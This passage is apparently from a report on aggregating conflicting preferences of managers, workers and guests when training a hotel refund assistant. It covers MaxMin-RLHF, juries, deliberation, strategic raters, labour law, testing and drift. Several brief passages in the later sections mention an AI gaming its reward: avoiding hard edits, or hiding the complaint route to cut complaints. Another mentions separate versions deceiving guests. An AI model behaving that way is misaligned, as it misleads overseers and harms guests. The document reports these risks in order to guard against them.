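*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) combines this goal with the usual drift penalty. At each training step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the model to raise that group's reward. It can also work without group labels, by assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retraining the reward models and repeating.

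They first showed that a single reward model can predict a minority's choices poorly. With two equally large groups of simulated raters, the model correctly predicted 70.4% of one group's choices. When the other group had ten times as many raters, it predicted only 42%, worse than guessing.

In a small test, 80% of the data favoured film reviews with a positive tone and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated the raters and judged the results. In one comparison, the MaxMin-RLHF model beat the untrained model 55.6% of the time by the less satisfied group's standards. A model given ordinary training on ratings with a ten-to-one majority won 45.0% of the time by the minority's standards.

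The film reviews were an easy case, because a review can be both positive and short. A guest can't both receive a credit and be refused one. To apply the rule to the hotel centre's ratings, let a group's reward for a reply be the share of its ratings that favour that reply. If the assistant gives a credit with probability p, the average rewards are:

- Managers: 0.8 − 0.6p
- Workers: 0.6 − 0.2p
- Guests: 0.2 + 0.6p

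If we ignore the drift penalty, the lowest group score is highest when p is 0.5. The assistant then gives a credit half the time and refuses the other half, and every group scores 50%. More credits would lower the managers' score below 50%, and fewer would lower the guests' score below 50%.

This is hard to defend as a refund policy, because two guests with the same cancelled flight could get opposite answers. The rule also discards much of the feedback. With rewards measured this way, it gives an even split whenever one group leans towards the credit and another leans against it, however slightly. Workers' ratings make no difference, and the answer would have been the same if only 51% of guests' ratings had favoured the credit.

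Training a model to answer in set proportions is also difficult. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small model to match how Americans divide on survey questions. The average distance from the real proportions (0 is a perfect match) was 0.22 before training and 0.13 afterwards on new questions. A version trained to match answers from a television quiz lost some of its creative ability.

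Finding the worst-off group requires a common scale. If guests' rewards ran from 2 to 8 instead of 0.2 to 0.8, guests would never appear worst off. Only managers' and workers' rewards would then affect the result, and because both groups lean towards refusal, the assistant would refuse every guest. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) scores each reply relative to the rewards of the group it is meant for. This can remove differences in units, but it can't show whether a point matters as much to a guest as to a manager.

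A related method needs no reward model. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) adapted DPO to reduce the prediction error, or loss, of the group where it is largest. Training gives a group's ratings more weight as its errors accumulate. The researchers mention company teams as possible groups, but their main test used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The worst-served country did better than under ordinary training, and the differences between countries shrank. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method can lower average performance, and that it helps little when groups supply similar amounts of data and their preferences are equally hard to learn.

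Loss is a poor measure of how badly a model predicts a group's choices, because a divided group has a high loss even when the prediction is perfect. Workers split 40 to 60 over the credit, so a perfect prediction of that split still has a loss of 0.67. The model could wrongly predict that managers choose the credit 48% of the time, instead of 20%, and their loss would still be slightly lower than the workers'. Training would then concentrate on workers, even though the model's predictions for them can't improve. Brodkey and colleagues point out more generally that a group below the maximum loss can still be far from its own best result.

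Later methods address other weaknesses. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF works less well when some groups supply much less data than others. Its own method first learns what the groups have in common, and did better in almost all the experiments. *APPA* (2026) gives more weight to all groups that have done badly so far, not only to the one doing worst.

The centre could also correct the imbalance by changing whom it asks for ratings. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) shows that when a deployer can collect only a limited number of ratings, choosing those that most improve the average can leave one group's needs unmet, even when the same number of ratings could have met everyone's. The centre has 1,600 ratings from guests and 100 from managers, so it should probably use its next hour of rating time to collect ratings from managers.

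### Juries made of predicted raters

With a jury, the deployer chooses whose judgment counts by deciding who fills the seats. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) tried this for deciding which social media comments are toxic. They used a public dataset of 107,620 comments, rated by 17,280 people who had each judged at least 20 comments and reported their age, race, gender and politics.

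A model learned to predict how each of these people would rate a new comment. It used the comment's text, the groups the person belonged to and the person's rating habits. The deployer then describes a jury, such as six women and six men. The software randomly draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each one and takes the median of those averages.

Predictions for individuals were off by an average of 0.62 points on a 0-to-4 scale, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives the same answer for everybody. When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries, they chose 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the dataset would have supplied, and their juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

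The hotel centre could use a jury's predicted verdict as the reward for a draft reply. If managers, workers and guests each had four seats, their ratings suggest the credit would average 5.6 of the 12 votes, slightly fewer than the refusal. With six seats for guests and three for each of the other groups, the credit would average 6.6. The seats act as weights, but staff can understand and challenge "four seats each" more easily than a number in a settings file.

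Unlike fixed weights, a jury would also let the centre give workers more seats for decisions about handovers and see which jurors would probably dissent. Gordon and colleagues' software also finds the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict. If replacing one guest with one manager would reverse it, someone should review that chat before it is used for training.

The main difficulty is a shortage of data. If the centre has ten managers who gave ten ratings each, it has very few people to draw from and half as many ratings per person as Gordon's team required. Judging by Orlikowski and colleagues' results, adding a description of each rater won't make up for the missing ratings.

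Having a model predict someone's vote is also different from having that person serve on a jury. Predicted jurors haven't read the chat and can't change their minds after hearing from someone else. In Coyne's terms, the predictions are evidence of what workers would probably think, but they give workers no authority. That authority belongs to whoever chooses the jurors. Gordon and colleagues describe an imaginary site owner who asks community members to try different juries and agree on one, and the centre could do the same with its staff and guests.

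### Different behaviour for workers and guests

The centre can resolve some disagreements by giving each group its own version of the assistant. For example, workers may want a draft that lists the booking terms and options in a few lines, while guests want a full explanation.

Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between a model that presents a range of views, one that follows a stated perspective or role, and one that gives each answer as often as a population would. A range of views could be useful on a worker's screen, where the assistant can set out the case for and against a credit, but a guest needs one decision. Matching the population's proportions would again give different answers to guests in the same situation.

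The simplest way to separate the versions is to label each request to show whether a worker or a guest will read the reply, and to train on preference pairs with the same labels. Ramesh and colleagues' method already includes such a label. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can respond to a group's name with a stereotype, so the centre should compare each version's replies with what that group actually prefers.

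*Modular Pluralism* (2024) instead uses several small models, each trained on one community's writing, to generate comments on a request. A large general model then summarises the comments or picks the one that best fits a requested perspective. In tests on American survey questions, ChatGPT matched a given group's most common answer 56.4% of the time with these comments and 53.1% without them. The large model needs no retraining, so a deployer that rents a closed model could use the method and add another community later. Jo objects that the method assumes each small model represents its community well, which is hard to check.

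Choosing between models gets harder as their number grows. In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 61 models from academic researchers and combined up to 32 of them in 14 ways. Systems that sent each request to one chosen model sometimes got worse as more models joined, while those that trained the models together did best. The hotel centre would have only two or three versions, and its software already identifies whether a worker or a guest is using the assistant, so choosing a version would require no guesswork.

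Separate versions can't settle a decision that affects both groups, such as whether a guest gets a credit, because there can be only one outcome. They can also lead the assistant to deceive a guest, for example by saying that a refund is impossible while telling a worker that the hotel usually agrees to refunds. Both versions should therefore use the same facts and reach the same decision about money, and differ only in wording and detail.

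### Writing a rule together

The methods above all take the groups' ratings as given. The groups could instead discuss why they disagree and write a rule before anyone rates more replies. *Position* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in which a model follows standards that everyone with a stake has negotiated, instead of trying to match their preferences.

Suppose all three groups would favour the credit 90% of the time for cancelled flights and 10% of the time for guests who changed their mind, as in the earlier example, but raters saw only the request for a refund and not the reason for it. Each rater then has to guess. If one manager in eight assumes a cancelled flight, managers will favour the credit 20% of the time:

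0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.1 = 0.2

If three workers in eight and seven guests in eight make the same assumption, workers will favour the credit 40% of the time and guests 80%. These figures match the centre's ratings, even though everyone in this example agrees about who deserves a credit.

In a meeting, this would probably come out within minutes, when a guest describes being stranded and a manager describes people who book three hotels and cancel two. The group could then write a rule about eligibility:

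- Give a credit (A) if the airline cancelled the flight and the guest has sent the airline's notice.
- Hand the chat to a worker (C) if the notice is missing or unclear.
- Otherwise, refuse and explain the policy (B).

Leaving handovers aside, if half the guests had a cancelled flight, the assistant would give credits in half of all chats, as often as under the worst-off-group rule. But each group would approve of the decision 90% of the time instead of 50%, because the credits would go to the guests all three groups wanted to help. Guests in the same situation would also get the same answer.

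The example assumes that missing context caused the entire conflict. If 90% of guests but only 30% of managers still favour a credit for cancelled flights after seeing the reason, the groups want different things. Discussion may still produce a compromise, such as half the price or a free change of date, but if it doesn't, someone has to decide.

Results from Dai and colleagues suggest that a clearer question helps somewhat. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. The researchers also approved at least 90% of a sample of the separate judgments, but less than 80% of the overall ones. The crowdworkers hadn't discussed their judgments, so these results show the effect of splitting a question, not of deliberation. Gordon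 and colleagues expect clearer tasks and discussion to settle only some disagreements, because people dispute what a word like "harassment" should cover.

To measure the effect of its meeting, the centre could ask ten people from each group to rate 50 chats beforehand and another 50 similar ones afterwards. Some people who didn't attend should rate the same chats, and half of them should receive the written rule before the second set. If agreement rises among those who only read the rule, but not among those who neither attended nor read it, the rule is probably clear. If agreement rises only among those who attended, they may share an understanding that the written rule leaves out, or they may have given in to the most senior person at the meeting.

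Managers could still dominate the discussion or reject its result. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council, advised by experts, should decide how much weight each group has. In a workplace, management would need to promise not to overrule the council. WeBuildAI's participants had a role closer to this, since they set the groups' voting shares themselves.

Once the centre has a rule, it can collect ratings again, this time asking only whether each reply applies the rule correctly. Most remaining disagreements should then be mistakes, so pooling the ratings makes sense again. Raters also need a way to report cases the rule doesn't cover, so that the group can revise it.

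### Choosing a rule

The centre should probably start with deliberation on the refund chats that divide the groups, since a good rule may make the other methods mostly unnecessary. It can then set limits for legal requirements and staff workload, and use separate versions for presentation. Protecting the worst-off group makes more sense for tone or length, where one reply can partly satisfy everyone, than for a yes-or-no decision about money.

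Most of the experiments took place outside the workplace. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists MaxMin-RLHF among methods that make the aggregation rule more explicit, but says some of this work is not yet settled practice. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), which also argues for keeping groups' preferences separate, used controlled data and leaves tests on data from working products to future research. Workplaces have used the simpler methods. Amazon blocked refund replies for ineligible orders. The encyclopedia's editors wrote rules together, but only one group took part, and nobody measured whether its members agreed more afterwards.

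| Rule | Disagreement it suits | Data it needs | Who gains power | Where it has been tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit or veto | One group's concern is a duty or a fixed capacity | Separate ratings for the goal and the limit, plus "allowed" or "not allowed" marks | Whoever sets the limit | Training limits: crowdworkers' ratings, now public (Dai and colleagues). Hard block: Amazon's returns system |
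| Protect the worst-off group | Groups have equal claims, and one reply can partly satisfy them all | Enough ratings from every group, on a common scale | The least satisfied group, and whoever defines the groups and the scale | Simulated raters (Chakraborty and colleagues) and public survey data (Ramesh and colleagues) |
| Jury | Reasonable people differ, and the right panel depends on the case | Many raters, each with a code and at least 20 ratings | Whoever fills the seats | A public dataset, with juries designed by 18 moderators (Gordon and colleagues) |
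| Separate versions | Groups want different wording or detail but can accept the same decision | Labelled ratings or writing from each group | Each group, over its own version | Public datasets (*Modular Pluralism*; Feng and colleagues) |
| Deliberation | Missing context, a vague question or a gap in the policy | A few dozen disputed chats, the facts behind them and people's time | Those in the room, if management accepts the result | One group of editors at an online encyclopedia |

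## Keeping feedback honest and checking the model after launch

A rule for combining ratings can use only the ratings people report, and each group at the hotel centre has reasons to misreport. A worker who expects the assistant to replace them may reject good drafts. A manager whose bonus depends on the refund budget may mark down even the credits they consider fair. A guest may give one star hoping the centre will offer them money to change it.

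People sometimes give misleading ratings without any motive to mislead. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer questions without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot. When the team removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority's judgment about harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. The centre can find inconsistent raters by asking the same question twice, some weeks apart. This won't catch someone who misleads deliberately, because they can give the same false answer both times.

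### Workers who expect to lose by helping

In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) showed 1,039 full-time American workers one of two short videos about AI at work. Both described the same AI abilities, but only one explained that companies can train AI on records of what their employees do. Workers who saw that version scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share their knowledge, for example by documenting their work or recording a demonstration. They were also more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, though that difference could be due to chance.

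These answers describe intentions. When the researchers asked for actual permission to train an AI on people's survey answers, the video reduced consent by only about 3%. Most participants (72%) managed someone, so they may not react as support workers would.

Few American workers seem to expect AI to replace them. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) reports an Ipsos survey in which 12% of Black workers and 4% of white workers thought AI would replace their job. The headline figure of two-thirds suggests that many more people fear a worse job than fear losing it. De Stefano's *Training your replacement one keystroke at a time* gives an example of a job getting worse, taken from the Guardian. An academic editor corrected the work of new "assistant editors", then discovered that they were an AI system. Her fee fell, although correcting the system's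 errors could take longer than editing from scratch.

People who train AI for a living are more pessimistic about their jobs. De Stefano cites a survey by the Communications Workers of America union in which 36% of AI data workers said they were training AI to replace them.

Workers may also worry about how using AI makes them look. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), about 30% of workers asked the researchers to leave information about their reliance on AI out of their feedback. A hotel worker with the same worry might rewrite a good draft, and the centre would record the change as a correction.

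Workers can have an economic reason to hold back when asked to help train a model. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why training an AI replacement can create a dilemma for workers*, summarises an economic model by Gans and Landry in which an employer needs a worker's help to train a system that will end the worker's job. The employer can't easily threaten to fire a worker who won't help, because that would also end the training, so it may have to offer the worker more or accept slower progress. The economic model doesn't measure how often this happens. Experts' help can be valuable, however. According to The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), general models picked out relevant financial news correctly about half the time at the investment firm Bridgewater, while a smaller model fine-tuned with its experts' help reached about 85%.

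### What exaggeration can achieve

Suppose the centre asks how generous the assistant should be with credits, from 0 (never offer one) to 10 (always offer one). Managers want 2, workers 5 and customers 8, so the mean is 5. If managers report 0 instead, the mean falls to about 4.3, which is closer to what they want. Customers can answer 10 to bring it back to 5, but then two of the three answers are false and the centre no longer knows how far apart the groups are.

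A group gains nothing by exaggerating when the setting is the median, or middle answer. The median is 5 whether managers report 2 or 0. They could change it only by reporting a number above 5, which would make the assistant more generous. Each group therefore does best by telling the truth, provided that it likes a setting less the further it is from its favourite.

The median doesn't reflect how much people care. If customers' true answer were 10 instead of 8, the result would still be 5. With only three groups, the middle group also decides the result.

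Reward training, which ranks replies by their Borda count, is easier to manipulate. In the earlier example with three colours, red won seven votes, blue six and green two. If the three people who liked blue best had falsely put red last, blue would have won with six votes, against five for green and four for red. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that raters have reason to act strategically once they understand the aggregation rule. Keeping the rule secret wouldn't help much, because the managers and engineers who chose it would still know it.

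Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example that also works at the hotel centre. Suppose managers care only about cost and guests care only about clarity:

| Reply | Low cost | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Curt refusal | 0.75 | 0 |

If both groups are honest, the full explanation wins by 1 to 0.75. If managers pretend to dislike clarity as much as they like low cost, their reported score for the explanation drops to 0 and the refusal wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Managers' real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while guests' falls from 0.5 to 0.

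A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group, is not strategyproof. They also proved that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit. This is because, by a classic voting theorem, such a method must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options. If the centre's three groups each act as one rater, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most a third of the best possible average benefit.

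Their compromise fits a separate reward to each rater, takes the median weight for each quality, such as cost or clarity, and trains the model on a cautious estimate of the result. Raters can still gain by lying, but the limit on that gain halves when each rater supplies four times as many ratings. The method needs many raters to come close to the best result. It also assumes that the assistant can change each quality without affecting the others. That isn't true of refunds, because more generous credits always cost more.

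A simple vote on each case is more practical. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that such votes are strategyproof when there are two options and each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. A vote records only which side someone is on, so exaggerating has no effect on the result. Letting one randomly chosen person decide is also strategyproof. That can be disastrous when a few people care a lot and the majority hardly cares, but the loss was limited in four sets of real choices, including those from the food-donation project.

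When the centre expects people to exaggerate, it should ask a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this guest qualify for a credit?", and count the votes instead of asking for a score out of ten. But even a strategyproof vote can't make workers honest if they could lose their jobs over their ratings. The proofs that such votes encourage honesty assume that people care only about what the assistant does.

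### Protecting the people who rate

The most important protection is to keep ratings out of performance records. In *AI-Powered Performance Feedback*, Tsai describes a system for analysing staff feedback whose results inform conversations but don't directly trigger pay changes or discipline. Tsai also proposes that unions or worker representatives help govern such systems, with explicit limits on disciplinary use and a way for workers to file grievances. The hotel centre should build these limits on disciplinary use into its software, so that shift managers can't open an individual's ratings.

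Managers and guests need different safeguards. Someone with no responsibility for the refund budget could rate a sample of the chats that managers rated, and a large gap between the two sets of ratings would be a reason to investigate. The centre should ask guests for ratings only after it has decided on their refund, and tell them their ratings can't change it.

Anonymity helps less in a small team. If only one person on the night shift speaks Polish, a table of ratings by shift and language identifies them. Comparing reports can also reveal someone's view. If 12 of 30 workers favour credits in one report and 11 of 29 do in the next, after someone leaves, readers can guess that this person favoured credits. The centre could combine groups of fewer than five and avoid publishing a new total after each departure.

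Measuring disagreement properly still requires a code for each rater. Someone outside the management line, such as a worker representative or an outside firm, could hold the list that connects codes to names.

Raters also need paid time, and how the centre calculates their pay affects what they do. Paying for each accepted draft encourages them to approve drafts, while paying for each error found becomes expensive as the assistant improves. Suppose a worker would want 50p for the effort of a careful check. If one draft in ten is wrong, a bonus of £5 per error makes checking worthwhile, but if only one in 200 is wrong, the bonus would have to be £100. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes planting some deliberately difficult tasks and paying a bonus for those. If the centre plants an error in one draft in 20, a £10 bonus is enough, but the centre must make sure that no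 planted error reaches a guest.

Unlike planted errors, matters of taste have no right answers. For these, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points to payment schemes that reward truthful opinions by comparing people's answers. Such schemes suit hired raters better than the centre's own workers, because a few pounds are unlikely to outweigh the fear of losing a job.

Giving workers a share in the gains deals with that fear more directly. In Gans and Landry's model, a credible bonus on completion removes the slowdown if it equals how much more the worker's job was worth than their next best option. Tying the bonus to the assistant's approval score would be a mistake, because workers could then earn it by approving everything. The centre could instead pay the bonus on a fixed date, or promise in writing that for a set period nobody will lose their job because of the assistant.

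In Cullen's survey, 70% of the workers who saw the video about training supported a right to sell their data individually. But Cullen and colleagues' economic model suggests that this could leave them worse off. If two workers' chats teach the assistant the same things, the centre needs only one worker's chats and can play the two off against each other until neither gets anything. If they bargain together, they can withhold both sets. Collective ownership in the model leaves the workers and the company better off than they would be without AI, though the model doesn't account for conflicts within a union.

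### Legal duties in December 2026

Article 26(7) of the European Union's AI Act will require employers to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system on them, but not to get their consent. This requirement was due to start in August 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus postponed it. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, published by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for this category of high-risk system. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the category includes employment. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 26 is in Section 3.

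Even then, the duty wouldn't cover every workplace assistant. DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* lists recruitment, performance evaluation, task allocation and the monitoring of workers among the high-risk uses. An assistant that only answers guests probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but an AI system that the centre used to score workers on how they handled the assistant's drafts could.

Shaping Tomorrow's *Europe Deferred Its Workplace-AI Rules to 2027* (2026) stresses that the postponement didn't change duties to consult workers under national law and collective agreements. In Germany, Section 87(1), number 6, of the Works Constitution Act gives an elected works council a right of co-determination over technical systems meant to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to systems capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend it. Software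 that records which worker accepted which draft would normally be covered.

A German employer therefore needs the works council's agreement before introducing such software, and a conciliation committee decides if they can't agree. This gives workers more power than a right to be informed would, and the council could insist on keeping ratings out of performance reviews. But the right covers monitoring, so it doesn't let the council set the refund policy. It also applies only where staff have elected a council.

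Workers in the United States have much weaker default rights. Cullen and colleagues note that American law generally gives employees no explicit rights over data from their work. De Stefano adds that a worker who refuses to help train AI takes a serious risk, because most employers can dismiss employees at will.

American unions have negotiated some protections. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* reports agreements that limit surveillance or protect against displacement. Cullen and colleagues cite the Screen Actors Guild's 2023 contract, which they say bars studios from training AI avatars on film recordings without consent. Such terms bind only the employers that signed them. Workers at a non-union hotel centre would get similar protections only if their employer chose to offer them, and would find them easier to trust in a written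 contract than in a staff newsletter.

### Testing before release

Even honest ratings can produce a bad assistant, so each group should judge the new version before guests use it. The centre could take 200 refund chats that arrived after it collected the training data, remove personal details, and have the current and new assistants reply to each. Managers, workers and recruited guests would see the same pairs of replies in random order, without knowing which version wrote them. At least half of each group should be people whose ratings weren't used in training, because the others may favour an assistant that learned their own tastes.

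Each group would answer the questions it is best placed to judge, such as whether a shift could keep a promise. Everyone would also say whether they found each reply acceptable. The results might look like this:

| Judged by | Current assistant acceptable | New assistant acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 70% | 82% |
| Workers | 66% | 58% |
| Guests | 61% | 74% |
| Average of the groups | 66% | 71% |

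The average rose, but workers found the new version worse, perhaps because it promises calls that nobody has time to make. The centre should decide before the test how large a fall in any group's figure would stop the release, allowing for the margin of error. It should also read the replies that workers rejected, since one recurring promise may be easy to fix.

Wojtowicz and colleagues used preferences from 2,387 people who had rated chatbot replies to test limits on how much any individual could lose. Stricter limits gave individuals more protection but lowered the average benefit, mainly because accommodating a few people's preferences left everyone else worse off. A limit for each group is easier to meet than one for each person, but the centre may still have to give up some of the average benefit.

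The test also needs at least one outcome that wasn't used in training, because the assistant may have learned to do well on the measures that were. The live comparison for OpenAI's GPT-4o update had this weakness. For refunds, a good choice is the share of guests who contact the centre again about the same problem within two weeks. Judging old chats can't reveal this, so the centre would give the new assistant a random tenth of live refund chats for a few weeks. If the centre later trains the assistant on repeat contacts, it will need a different outcome for the next test.

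### Watching for drift

An assistant that passed its test can get worse without any new training. The refund policy may change, a vendor may replace the underlying model, or an airline strike may bring requests that were rare in the training data. If the centre keeps training on live feedback, the assistant may also learn to raise its reward without doing better work, as Cursor's coding model did by avoiding difficult edits.

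The easiest warning sign to track is the share of chats that end in a credit, a refusal or a handover. Suppose the assistant normally hands over 20% of 1,000 refund chats a week. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so chance alone will rarely push the weekly figure below 16% or above 24%. A figure outside that range is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a fault, because a strike can affect hundreds of guests at once.

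To find the cause, the centre can rerun a fixed set of test chats each month and keep some old replies for people to rate again:

- If the assistant now answers the test chats differently, someone has probably changed the model, the prompt or the documents it uses.
- If its answers are the same but live results are worse, guests' requests or circumstances have probably changed.
- If people now rate the same old replies differently, their standards have changed, and the latest ratings aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

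*Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests checking the raters as well. A deployer shows people replies from two models, one known to be better, and sees how often they choose its replies. This helps to identify careless guests. The check would be unfair to someone who prefers the "worse" model for a good reason, such as its shorter answers.

### Reopening the weights and handling complaints

Managers, workers and guests may also change their minds about how much each group should count. The centre could review the weights every six months, and sooner if the refund policy changes or handovers exceed the limit workers agreed to. Outcomes are better triggers than dissatisfaction, because a group that can force a review by giving low ratings has a reason to give them. New weights should apply only to the next round of training. Before the groups decide, they should see how the old and new weights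 would treat the same chats, so nobody can present a change in policy as a technical adjustment.

Individuals shouldn't have to wait for a review. A guest who thinks the assistant wrongly refused a refund needs a clear link to a person who can reverse the decision, and a date by which they'll get an answer. Workers need to be able to report a harmful pattern, or the misuse of their ratings, to someone other than their own manager. Whoever handles a complaint should record whether the assistant broke a rule or followed a bad one. Engineers can correct the assistant when it breaks a rule, but the people who agreed the rule need to see complaints about the rule itself.

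The centre shouldn't reward the assistant for receiving fewer complaints, since it could learn to stop telling guests they can complain. Someone should regularly check that the link still appears in refusals and that a person answers.
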